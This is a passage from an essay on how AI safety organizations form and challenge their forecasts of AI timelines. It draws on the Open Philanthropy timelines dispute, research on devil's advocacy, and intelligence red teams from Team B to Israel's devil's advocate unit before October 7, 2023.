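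In 2021 Lifland generally assumed that people in AI safety were biased toward short timelines, or had joined the field because they already held them. Knowing about the problem evidently didn't make him immune to it. The people who influenced him may still have been right, and spending time with them may have exposed him to good arguments. With a note written in mid-2024, he could have separated the effect of the arguments from the effect of being around those people. By the time he looked back, he could no longer say how much each had contributed.

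The early part of the record also combines answers to different questions. Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070 is a guess based on the 30% chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040. His November 2020 figure of 2030 referred to a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. He clearly moved toward much shorter timelines between those dates, but the record doesn't show that he moved by exactly 40 years.

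During 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. In August the authors discovered that they hadn't all been answering the same question. Their supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for government action and other deliberate slowdowns, but they had given this little thought, and some had assumed that no such slowdown would happen. They agreed to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible. Some of their earlier disagreement may therefore have been about politics rather than the technology.

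Lifland and his colleagues tried not to look at their forecasting model's results while choosing its inputs, in case they steered it toward what they already believed. Lifland disclosed one exception, in which he had looked at a simpler model's results before setting some of his inputs. Recording exceptions like this takes almost no effort, and it lets later readers see which estimates were independent.

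### What Open Philanthropy believed

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) asked readers to correct his account of what Open Philanthropy had believed about AI. He believed that the funder and its allies in Oxford had thought AGI was about 30 years away and the chance of ruin was below 10%, and that these mistaken views had controlled its grants. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization that had sought money from Open Philanthropy.

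As evidence, he cited two staff reports. One, by Ajeya Cotra, used comparisons with biology to estimate a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. The other put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He also recalled staff telling him that funding decisions would reflect similar views. He wanted to know whether anyone with shorter timelines or greater fear of AI had decided where substantial money went. Mere tolerance of dissent wouldn't change his mind. He said in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* on the Effective Altruism Forum that only views from before ChatGPT's release counted, because the release had changed which opinions earned "contemptuous looks".

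Some of the people who knew Open Philanthropy best accepted the numbers but rejected his conclusion. Replying to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter agreed that a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarized the organization's beliefs around 2020. But the commenter argued that these beliefs had made little difference to technical grants, because people almost always want to act on scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risks, which they find easier to influence. Another commenter estimated that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at such scenarios, and added that this could have happened even if all the relevant staff had thought AGI was more than 30 years away.

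Yudkowsky had inferred the funder's decisions from its probabilities, and his critics replied that the decisions also depended on leverage. He was not persuaded. He argued that funders who mostly expect AI to come late and do no harm, but pay for some papers "just in case", tend to get papers that do more harm than good. He thought researchers would know what their funder really believed and adjust to it. One researcher recalled that an Open Philanthropy employee had refused to discuss their beliefs to keep grantees from adopting them.

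Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the funder's AI work from 2016 to 2022, replied that he had spent significant time asking what the funder should do if AGI were ten, five or three years away. He thought it could make good decisions without precise predictions. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and said that this affected how highly he prioritized the subject. In 2021 he again gave at least 10% by 2036, so five years of planning for early AI had apparently not raised his stated figure.

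That is weak evidence against scenario capture, because "at least 10%" is a lower bound. Karnofsky's credence could have risen from 12% to 35% and both statements would still have been true. By the time of the dispute, after several years of rapid AI progress, he put the probability at more than 50% by about 2031. An exact figure from each year would have shown how much of the rise came before that progress.

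The most precise evidence came from Toby Ord's reply to Yudkowsky. In 2017, Ord had asked eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing their probability of AGI by each date, without seeing each other's curves. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the group's median was 2034, then only 17 years away. If the two people with the latest dates had left the institute, the group's median would still have been 2034, while the average would have fallen from about 2041 to 2032.

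Ord's record is strong evidence that this group didn't expect AGI to take 30 years. It doesn't cover the institute's director, Nick Bostrom, or show who controlled any money. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered people close to Open Philanthropy as generally having shorter timelines than those in Cotra's report. He may well be right, but he was relying on an impression from several years earlier.

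A similar exercise at Open Philanthropy in 2020 could have settled what its staff believed, and whether the people approving grants held different views from the people who wrote the reports. Answering Yudkowsky's question about power would also have required recording, for each grant, which scenario it was for, how likely the person approving it thought that scenario was, and how much leverage they thought the grant had. Such a record still couldn't have shown whether the beliefs were reasonable or whether grantees had adjusted their views to win funding.

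A written record did help correct a smaller point in the same discussion. Yudkowsky said that superforecasters had given AI a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another participant looked up the 2022 persuasion tournament's report and found that the figure was at least 5%, which was still low for something AI systems achieved in July 2025.

Organizations sometimes have good reasons to keep their probability estimates private. One person on LessWrong recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously. They wanted this kept secret because they feared it would attract others to AI who didn't also see the danger. Another commenter wished that people would more often publish hashes of beliefs they couldn't share. A hash is a short code calculated from a text that nobody can practically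 turn back into the text. An organization could publish the hash of its staff's answers now and the answers in five years, and anyone could then check that they matched. It would have to add random characters to the text before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could find a single percentage by hashing every possible value.

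## Red teams and devil's advocates assigned to the neglected scenario

An organization can assign people to argue for the neglected scenario or to work as if it were true. Repeated surveys may show that staff now give long timelines little credence, but they don't make anyone think about what such a future would require. Intelligence agencies have tried such assignments since the 1970s, and psychologists have tested the simpler versions in experiments.

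### Four ways to organize dissent

The easiest option is a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against whatever the rest of a meeting favors. An organization can also set up a permanent unit to challenge other people's work, or give the same evidence to two teams and compare their conclusions. A more ambitious option is a planning team that chooses projects as if the neglected scenario were going to happen.

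| Design | What the dissenters receive | What they produce | Who must answer them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | The draft plan | Objections, usually in the same meeting | The plan's authors |
| Standing unit | Any draft it asks for, with the evidence behind it | Written reviews and alternative papers | The head of the department that wrote the draft |
| Two teams | The same question and evidence as the other team | A rival estimate | The other team, in front of whoever commissioned the exercise |
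| Planning team | The neglected scenario and some staff time | Projects to stop and projects to start | The director, who funds the new projects or writes down why not |

Suppose 10 of a team's 14 projects have come to depend on short timelines. A devil's advocate might spend an hour criticizing that dependence, while a planning team might spend a month planning as if AI won't do all the research at any leading company before 2040. The planning team would then name the projects it would drop and propose others, such as training students who won't do their best work for another six years.

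Dissenters are easy to ignore when nobody has to answer them. During the Vietnam War, George Ball of the State Department acted as a devil's advocate on President Johnson's policies. Marchio writes in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* that senior officials repeatedly dismissed him. When the intelligence agencies later considered creating a devil's advocate of their own, a former head of analysis at the CIA cited Ball as a reason to doubt that it would work.

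### Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

Experiments on devil's advocacy often ask people to recommend a strategy for a company. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, some participants received only a proposal from staff experts, which researchers call the expert approach. Others received a devil's advocate's criticism, in writing or on videotape. Another group received dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also argues for an alternative.

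Early results conflicted, and in 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined them in a meta-analysis. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that he found people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, add that both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had outperformed the expert approach, in which nobody questions an expert's proposal. That is a fairly low bar, since the expert approach is about the least critical way to make a decision.

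*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared the two methods with discussion aimed at consensus, using groups of middle managers who were rising quickly in their companies. Groups using either method made better decisions than consensus groups, and practice helped, but their members accepted the decisions less readily. A manager who wants staff to carry out a plan with conviction would have to weigh that lower acceptance against the better decisions.

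Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found one reason for the advantage. Groups using either method produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member did alone, while consensus groups didn't.

Less evidence shows that an alternative plan adds anything to criticism. Schweiger and colleagues found no difference between the two methods. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups and found that those with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions but took longer to write their plans. These results don't favor a planning team over a devil's advocate, which takes less work, but the participants were planning for companies they would never run. A real planning team could also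 change what the organization does.

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, doubted that role-playing could replace real disagreement. In an experiment she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), people sat in groups of four with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They chose among eight levels of compensation, from less than $75,000 to more than $525,000, and every participant favored less than $150,000. The messages they saw from the others were scripted. In some groups everyone seemed to agree, while in others one person argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, with identical arguments in both cases.

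Afterward, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position. Nemeth concludes that the technique seems to have the opposite of its intended effect. But this comparison only shows that the advocate did worse than a sincere dissenter. An organization where everyone already agrees would want to know whether having an advocate is better than having no dissenter.

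Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it helps a group to know what a devil's advocate really thinks. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every condition. Some participants thought she was sincere. Others knew that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and were told either nothing about her real opinion, that she disagreed with the script, or that she agreed with it. Only the sincere dissenter led people to think of more solutions, and more creative ones, than they otherwise would; even an advocate known to agree with the script did not. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone playing a part because they can't persuade that person to change position.

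These experiments were short sessions held by computer, and the second rated people's ideas without testing whether a decision turned out well. But *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a similar result from an experiment with 201 employees and managers in 67 groups of three, whose members either all favored the same option or were split. Real disagreement reduced confirmation bias in the groups' search for information more than a devil's advocate did, and the researchers attributed much of the effect to how confident people were.

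The benefits of disagreement are less clear in real companies. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), a meta-analysis of 78 articles, notes that four decades of research on managers who disagree about strategy had produced no consistent findings. De Dreu and Weingart also report evidence that conflict can hurt teams.

An AI safety organization that wants a case for long timelines should therefore look first for someone who already expects them. The last round of probabilities will show whether there is one. In the example with nine employees, one gave short timelines only 5%. Whoever keeps the confidential list could ask that employee privately whether they would argue the case openly. If they agree, nobody should introduce them as the devil's advocate.

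### Colby's challenge mechanism

William Colby had been director of central intelligence for a month when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. Three weeks later he told Henry Kissinger, the national security advisor, that the intelligence agencies needed "an automatic challenge" to their consensus. A memo sent with the first proposals predicted that everyone would want such a mechanism and then argue over the details.

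One of Colby's deputies, Daniel Graham, tried the idea at once by having a staff member act as devil's advocate at a January 1974 meeting of China analysts. He also suggested adding a clearly labeled "artificial" dissent to estimates that the agencies had approved unanimously year after year. An AI safety organization could do the same for a planning scenario that passes every annual review without objection, since that is the scenario that most needs to be challenged.

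Colby's staff finished a study of the idea in November 1974, based mainly on interviews with current and former intelligence managers. Some said a devil's advocate would take increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone would know it was an act. Others worried about confusing policymakers. One senior officer asked what readers were supposed to do with a contrary assessment that the agencies had no reason to believe. Many thought analysts should challenge one another while they were still drafting.

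The managers had an obvious interest in rejecting a unit that would criticize their work, but Nemeth's findings about 25 years later supported their objection about artificiality. The study also acknowledged that the options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have any real impact.

Richard Shryock, who led the office that wrote the study, thought the advocate should help analysts notice what they had overlooked rather than confuse readers by sending dissenting views to policymakers. He wanted someone who didn't share the analysts' preconceptions and didn't read all the current intelligence. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for national estimates, objected to creating a formal institution. He agreed that majorities are sometimes wrong, but thought it rash to assume that they always are.

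In February 1975 Samuel Wilson, who later backed the Defense Intelligence Agency's experiment with percentages, sent Colby a compromise proposal. Under it, Carver would appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do great harm if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby ever decided on the proposal. In 1982 a review panel was still recommending that the agencies try the technique on one or two subjects.

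### Team A and Team B

The best-known American experiment in organized dissent began with the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers who believed that US intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet progress in strategic weapons. In August 1975 the board asked for a competing analysis. CIA director William Colby put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to one in 1976.

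Three outside groups, each called a B Team, examined the agencies' evidence on Soviet air defenses, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. Team A consisted of the analysts already writing that year's estimate. The two sides worked mostly apart, then met formally three times after the B Teams had finished their first drafts.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that the two technical exercises worked well, with real give-and-take and a constructive contribution from the B Teams. The exercise on Soviet objectives, in which the Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the B Team, went badly. The committee concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome, because they represented only one segment of expert opinion. Pipes's team also spent much of its effort attacking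 old estimates, although its task was to write an alternative to the new one, and Marchio calls its report a lengthy polemic.

The agencies also made a mistake by sending relatively junior specialists to debate prominent and articulate opponents. The two sides had different assignments, since the official estimate covered far more than the B Teams' questions. Someone then leaked details to the press. Senator Gary Hart thought the exercise was little more than cover for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker.

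The committee didn't judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing real weaknesses in the CIA's methods, including mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as you do. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) is more critical of a prominent view in the team's report, that Moscow was seeking the ability to win by striking first. It argues that even if Soviet missiles could in theory have destroyed American ones, Moscow probably couldn't have gained anything tangible from it. Both assessments could be correct, because Team B could have found real flaws in the CIA's estimate and still replaced it with a worse one.

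It is hard to say why the technical exercises went better. Their questions were narrower and depended more on measurement, but their members may also have been less committed to one answer. An AI safety organization could start with similarly narrow, measurable questions. For example, it could ask two teams how much AI is speeding up research at one company before asking them whether the world is on a short timeline.

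Team B also illustrates a risk of using sincere dissenters. Its members apparently believed what they wrote, which was part of the problem, because advisers who already disliked the estimates had helped choose them. A funder who picks a red team from people known to share its view of AI would be doing the same thing. The committee recommended outside reviews by groups that broadly represent expert opinion. For a planning team, this could mean choosing one person who expects long timelines, one who is undecided, and one who expects short timelines but is willing to assume long ones for the exercise.

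Red team members should record their credences before they start, since a few months of planning on long timelines could make them expect long timelines. Their dissent would then be sincere but not based on evidence.

### The Red Cell and the Dutch devil's advocate

Within days of the September 11 attacks in 2001, the CIA created the Red Cell, a small unit that writes unconventional papers meant to provoke thought rather than serve as authoritative assessments. Marchio considers the unit a success and notes that it closely resembles the 1974 proposals that managers had found most acceptable. That resemblance does little to recommend it, given what the study said about the acceptable options. The Red Cell had also existed for about 13 months when the agencies issued their mistaken estimate on Iraq.

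In 2005, the commission that investigated the intelligence failure on Iraq called for groups with a license "to be troublesome". It insisted that they take truly contrarian positions and not just harder lines, because it considered taking a harder line a flaw of Team B. In 2002, a red team that only asked whether Iraq was even more dangerous than the agencies believed would have pushed them further into error.

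An AI safety organization's red team could easily reinforce the planning scenario instead of challenging it, because imagining how things might go wrong is a large part of the organization's work. If the organization already plans on short timelines, a red team that asks "What if AI arrives even sooner?" strengthens that assumption. Someone needs to ask what the organization would regret if AI came late or proved easier to control. If it plans on long timelines, the question should be what it would regret if AI came early or proved harder to control.

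The Dutch military intelligence service has had a devil's advocate since 2008. Claver's *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch military intelligence* describes a small team that reports directly to the service's director and has full access to information. In its early years the team conducted dozens of reviews a year, and it discusses its findings with the analysts concerned. Claver argues that the aim is to test an assessment's logic, not to prove it wrong, and warns of "contrarian fatigue" if the team challenges colleagues carelessly. He presents the work as genuine criticism based on investigation. If analysts see it that way, the team, despite its name, may avoid the weakness Nemeth found in role-playing.

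*Devil's Advocacy within Dutch military intelligence (2008-2020)* (Claver and van de Meeberg, 2021) describes how the service's devil's advocate office gradually took on other work. When budgets tightened in 2012, its staff designed a system for linking money to intelligence needs. The office also came to review the service's whole process and tell management how customers rated the results. Some departments began to see its reviews as a tool of management rather than feedback from colleagues. They had a point, since analysts have less reason to be frank with reviewers who also help management decide what to fund.

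Support from senior leaders kept the office going. Claver believes the office has made the service's work more credible, but he holds the post himself, so a record of the errors it caught would be better evidence.

### When an objection carries information

How much a director should worry about a red team's objection depends on how often the team objects to estimates that turn out to be right. By Bayes' rule, an objection multiplies the odds that an estimate is wrong by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of wrong estimates the team objects to divided by the share of right estimates it objects to. If the team objects equally often to both, the ratio is 1, and the fact that it objected doesn't change the odds.

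Suppose that 10% of estimates are wrong, and that the red team objects to 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. Of 100 estimates, ten are wrong and the team objects to four of them. It also objects to nine of the 90 that are right. Four of its 13 objections are therefore justified, so an objection raises the probability that an estimate is wrong from 10% to about 31%.

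| The team objects to | Objections per 100 estimates | Justified objections | Chance of error after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every estimate | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Half of all estimates, whether right or wrong | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 80% of wrong ones and 50% of right ones | 53 | 8 | 15% |
| 40% of wrong ones and 10% of right ones | 13 | 4 | 31% |

When the team objects to an estimate, the chance that the estimate is wrong triples, from 10% to about 31%. A director could easily miss this and dismiss the team as unreliable, because nine of its 13 objections are mistaken. The absence of an objection is also mildly reassuring, because only six of the other 87 estimates are wrong, or about 7%.

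The same team misses six of the ten errors. *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, argues that when the stakes are as high as war, analysts should tolerate more false alarms to miss fewer real dangers. In the table, a team that objects to 80% of the wrong estimates catches twice as many errors, but the director must look into 53 objections to find them. That may be worth doing for the few assumptions that an organization's whole strategy depends on, but on routine projects staff would probably stop reading the objections.

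These figures apply when someone knows only that the team has objected. The team's reasons can still be valuable. If a devil's advocate who objects to everything finds that a forecast relies on a test AI systems had already seen in training, the director can check this and should take it seriously. A duty to object can make someone search where nobody else would, but the director then has to judge each argument, because the advocate would have objected whether or not the forecast was sound.

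A small organization also can't measure its red team's record quickly. If it reviews 20 assumptions a year and 10% are wrong, it will see only about two errors, and many of the assumptions won't resolve for years. The red team can instead give a probability with each objection, which the organization can add to its forecast log. Someone assigned to argue that AI won't automate research before 2040 could write the strongest case they can, then add that they personally think it is 30% likely. The probability would also answer the officer who asked in 1974 what readers were supposed to do with a dissenting assessment.

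## Israel's devil's advocate unit, from 1973 to October 2023

The longest trial of devil's advocates has been in Israel, where military intelligence set up a permanent unit of them after Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise in October 1973. The unit was still operating when Hamas attacked from Gaza on October 7, 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. In the weeks before that attack, the unit's head told Israel's leaders that their main assumption about Hamas was wrong, but the warning had no visible effect.

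### The 1973 concept and the Agranat Commission

Before the 1973 war, analysts at Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, relied on what Israelis later called "the concept", which held that Egypt would not start a war until it had the long-range aircraft or missiles to strike Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not start one without Egypt. The first claim had once been a fair account of Egyptian thinking. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without those weapons, and the analysts kept relying on the concept.

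Aman's analysts explained away contrary evidence piece by piece. They took Egypt's build-up along the Suez Canal for an exercise and attributed Syria's to fear of an Israeli attack. They had no good explanation when the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of both countries, yet on October 5 they still called war unlikely, and it began the next afternoon. A lieutenant, Binyamin Siman-Tov, had argued in writing that the Egyptian exercise was cover for an attack, but his superior didn't pass the argument on to Aman's headquarters.

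Explaining away warning signs one by one hides their combined weight. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of war at 2%, then sees four signs, each twice as likely if war is coming as if it isn't. No single sign looks decisive, but if the four are independent, together they multiply the odds by 16 and raise the probability to about 25%. An analyst who dismisses each sign before looking at the next will still put the chance at 2%.

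Prime Minister Golda Meir appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the chief justice. In April 1974 it recommended removing the army's chief of staff and the head of Aman. Israel also tried to make sure its leaders would hear more than one assessment. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes how the army's regional commands began writing analyses that competed with Aman's. The Mossad (foreign intelligence), the Shin Bet (domestic security) and the Foreign Ministry each formed their own analysis department.

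The commission had also proposed an adviser to the prime minister who would oversee all three intelligence agencies. The agencies indicated that they would isolate anyone who took the job, and prime ministers didn't want a go-between. Several attempts to create the post soon failed.

Aman remained the only agency that could produce an overall intelligence assessment, and by 2023 it had little competition in analyzing Gaza. Hanauer and Connell (2024) found in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* that the Mossad and the Shin Bet offered little analysis of emerging threats there.

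### How the unit worked

Israelis call the unit Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "on the contrary". It criticized the analysis departments' papers and wrote opposing ones. It also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the rest of the defense establishment thought unlikely. According to Kuperwasser, its officers were experienced people whom the analysts respected, and their memos went straight to the office of Aman's director and to all the major decision-makers. He ran the research division until 2006, so he had received the unit's criticism himself, but he also had a reason to present his division as open to it.

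Any analyst could write a "different opinion" memo disputing their own department's conclusion, but few did. Kuperwasser suggests that the official assessments may already have included the analysts' views. Another possible explanation is that analysts were afraid to write the memos. Kuperwasser says senior officers didn't criticize people who wrote them, but Hanauer and Connell describe an organization so hierarchical that officials stifled dissent.

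A 2023 history of the unit by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, based on internal documents, describes several problems. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the book from the Israeli research institute INSS, reports that analysts tended to take the unit's criticism personally. If the unit kept unsettling them, it risked being shut out of their discussions. Its staff couldn't know every subject as well as the specialists did, and the growing volume of data made this worse. They also found many assessments hard to challenge because the analysts had written them unclearly or mixed several claims together.

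The historians conclude that the unit's effectiveness depended heavily on how much Aman's director trusted its head. That is a serious weakness, because a director who feels sure of an assumption has little reason to trust someone who keeps attacking it.

Four former leaders or senior members of the unit each contributed a case to the book. They wrote about Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in May 2000, the discovery of a nuclear reactor in Syria, the Arab Spring, and a cruise missile that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, turned out to have during the 2006 war. The review calls the missile and the Arab Spring surprises, so Aman had been surprised before 2023 despite having a devil's advocate. Four selected cases can't show how often the unit caught errors or how often it objected to correct assessments.

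The historians thought the unit should be judged by whether it made analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence and state their assumptions more clearly, not by whether its assessments came true. That may be a fair way to judge a critic whose job is to disagree, but it makes failure hard to notice, because the unit could have met this standard in September 2023, the month before Hamas's attack.

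The unit had also shrunk. It had only two officers on the day of the attack, according to a February 2025 Army Radio report cited in All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures*. They could challenge the research division's assessments but not the work of the rest of Aman. The INSS review says an earlier director, Tamir Hayman, had decided to make the unit a civilian body, which is hard to reconcile with a staff of two officers.

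### The belief that Hamas was deterred

By 2023 Israel's leaders had a new concept. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army report reveals years of misreading Hamas*, the military's inquiry later found that they had thought Hamas, which had ruled Gaza since 2007, was more interested in governing than fighting. They also believed an 11-day Israeli operation in May 2021 had hurt Hamas enough to deter it.

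Hamas stayed out of the fighting between Israel and a smaller armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, as recently as May 2023. This seemed to confirm that Hamas was deterred, but an organization preparing a surprise attack would have stayed out too. Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* reports the intelligence inquiry's finding that Hamas had publicly sought a ceasefire while secretly preparing to break through the army's Gaza Division. If Hamas was about as likely to stay quiet while planning an attack as while deterred, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, and two years of quiet should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

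Aman already had evidence that did distinguish between the two. In 2022 it obtained Hamas's plan for the attack, which Israelis called "Jericho Wall", and dismissed the plan as unrealistic, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*.

The concept also affected where Israel gathered intelligence. Leaders considered Iran, Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank more urgent, and Hanauer and Connell found that officials had therefore moved intelligence resources away from Gaza. This is closer to scenario capture than the mistaken estimate on Iraq was, because a decision about priorities made it harder to find evidence against the belief that justified it. An AI safety organization could do the same if it expected short timelines and then stopped paying anyone to study what might slow AI down.

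### What the unit's head said in September 2023

The unit's head described his warnings in a letter dated December 3, 2023, which Israel's Channel 12 obtained. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarizes the broadcast, which didn't name him. He wrote that he had set out his case in two papers, dated September 21 and 26, which went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. He repeated it at Aman's annual strategic assessment session on September 26 and in a weekly debate before Aman's director the next day.

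He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery.

He was right about what Hamas wanted and roughly right about when. But in Channel 12's account he gave no date, place or method. A "confrontation" could have meant a few days of rocket fire, which Israel had been through many times, and someone who accepted his argument might have prepared for that instead of a mass ground attack. He also wrote the letter describing his warnings after the attack had proved him right, so the papers themselves would be better evidence.

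Other people had some of what his warning lacked.

| Who | When | What they had noticed | What they didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the devil's advocate unit | September 21–27 | Hamas had reasons to start a confrontation soon | Date, place and method |
| A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for Aman | July to early October | Hamas had rehearsed the Jericho Wall plan | Date |
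| The Gaza Division | After the sergeant's first warnings | Hamas planned a large invasion and might take up to 250 hostages | Date |
| The Shin Bet | Night of October 6 | Many Israeli SIM cards had come into use in Gaza | Whether it was another exercise |

These accounts come largely from leaks to the press, and it is easy to pick out the right four warnings in hindsight. Still, the first two complement each other. The unit's head challenged the belief that Hamas didn't want to attack, and the sergeant challenged the belief that it couldn't. These two halves of the concept reinforced each other, since officers who thought Hamas was deterred could treat its training as a show, and officers who thought it couldn't carry out a large attack had less reason to worry about its motives. The devil's advocate unit could have combined the two arguments, but if Army Radio is right about the limits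 on the unit's authority, the sergeant's work was outside its remit.

### Why the dissent changed nothing

The unit's small size may explain why its warning wasn't more specific, since with more staff it might have found the sergeant's evidence. But its low standing doesn't explain why leaders ignored the warning it did give. Its papers reportedly reached every decision-maker, and their author spoke in front of Aman's director.

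Nobody seems to have been required to answer the unit's memos. Kuperwasser lists who received them and says these readers took the conclusions seriously, but he mentions no duty to reply. Even a written reply rejecting a memo's argument might have helped, because someone would have had to decide which precautions were worth taking in case the memo was right.

Suppose a general thinks there is a 1% chance of a large attack in the next month. If an attack came, reinforcing the border would prevent losses 50 times as great as its cost, so it is worth doing if the chance of attack is above 2%. A warning that is three times as likely before an attack as at other times raises the chance from 1% to about 3%. The general should then send the troops, even while 97% sure that no attack is coming. Israel's leaders instead asked whether Hamas was deterred, which gave the unit a much harder task than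 showing that an attack was likely enough to justify reinforcing the border.

A duty to reply might not have helped if leaders were too committed to a particular answer. Jones and Pinfold, in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, argue that the intelligence agencies deferred to mistaken assumptions and short-sighted priorities set by the prime minister's office. Hanauer and Connell also put most of the blame on leaders, who held to their preconceptions despite repeated warnings. If they are right, an officer inside Aman was arguing against a policy that his director couldn't change. But the director could have changed Aman's assessment, and the army could have moved troops without anyone abandoning the policy.

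Leaders may also have discounted the warning because the unit's job was to disagree, and it regularly wrote about dangers that nobody else thought likely. A reader in September 2023 could therefore have taken the papers for another exercise, although their author apparently believed them. If the papers had stated a probability, readers would have known whether the warning was an exercise or the author's actual view.

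The experiments on dissent suggest relying on someone who sincerely disagrees, and Aman had such a person in the Unit 8200 sergeant. She had evidence, and shortly before the attack she wrote to the Gaza Division's intelligence chief and other senior officers that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". Hanauer and Connell quote a lieutenant colonel's response to her warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." They add that Aman was especially inclined to dismiss women, including the soldiers who watched the border and reported what they saw. Officials ignored both assigned and sincere dissenters, so the devil's advocate unit's artificial role can't fully explain why it was ignored.

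False alarms had probably made everyone's warnings less credible. According to some press reports, Hamas first planned to attack on the eve of Passover in the spring of 2023, then called it off after noticing changes in the positions of Israeli forces. The army reportedly concluded that the warning had been mistaken. If those reports are accurate, a good warning had prevented an attack and made the next warning less credible. A forecast log would also have scored the warning as a false alarm, so anyone who logs warnings should also record what people did in response.

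Ynet's *The war as an intelligence lab* offers a different explanation, that Israel had failed to understand its enemy for many years. On this view, Aman needed better knowledge of Hamas more than it needed better arguments. This is partly right, because if few people understood how Hamas made decisions, few could have judged whether the unit's head was right. But he read Hamas well, so at least one person in Aman was evidently capable of understanding it.

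These explanations overlap, and a single case can't show which mattered most. The unit may still have been useful during those 50 years, since an error it helped to correct would have left no disaster to investigate. But the case shows that a standing devil's advocate can do its job and reach the right people in time without changing anything. An organization that copies the unit will get dissent, but will need some other arrangement to make its leaders act on that dissent.

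### The inquiries and the reforms

The military published a 19-page report on February 27, 2025, after completing 18 General Staff-level investigations. According to Izso and Tawfeeq's *Investigation highlights Israeli intelligence failures in lead-up to Hamas' October 7 attack*, the report acknowledged gaps in Aman's understanding of Hamas's goals, decisions and plans. A summary by the Center for Israel Education (2025) also lists a lack of critical internal review of intelligence estimates among the findings. That finding is hard to reconcile with the account of the unit's head, who says he criticized the central estimate four times in a week. Internal review existed, at least on paper, but it did not change the estimate.

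Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, accepted responsibility and was already about to step down. Aman's own investigation found that nobody in the directorate had been negligent. In Ynet's *Examining the failures of Israel's intelligence on October 7*, a critic accepts that finding but argues that Aman's conclusions show how attached it still is to its old idea of itself. He complains that it behaves like a research institute. Unlike a research institute, an agency responsible for warning has to care whether anyone acted on a dissenting paper it published.

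In November 2025 a panel of retired officers under Sami Turgeman, which had been checking the military's investigations, judged several of them inadequate. Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir, then asked another retired general, Roni Numa, to conduct a new inquiry into the handling of Jericho Wall, the evidence the unit most needed. Later that month Zamir summoned senior officers, including the head of Aman, to tell them his decisions about their commands, Israel Hayom reported. In October 2026 the Gaza Division's former intelligence officer was contesting the army's decision to hold him personally responsible, according to Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026).

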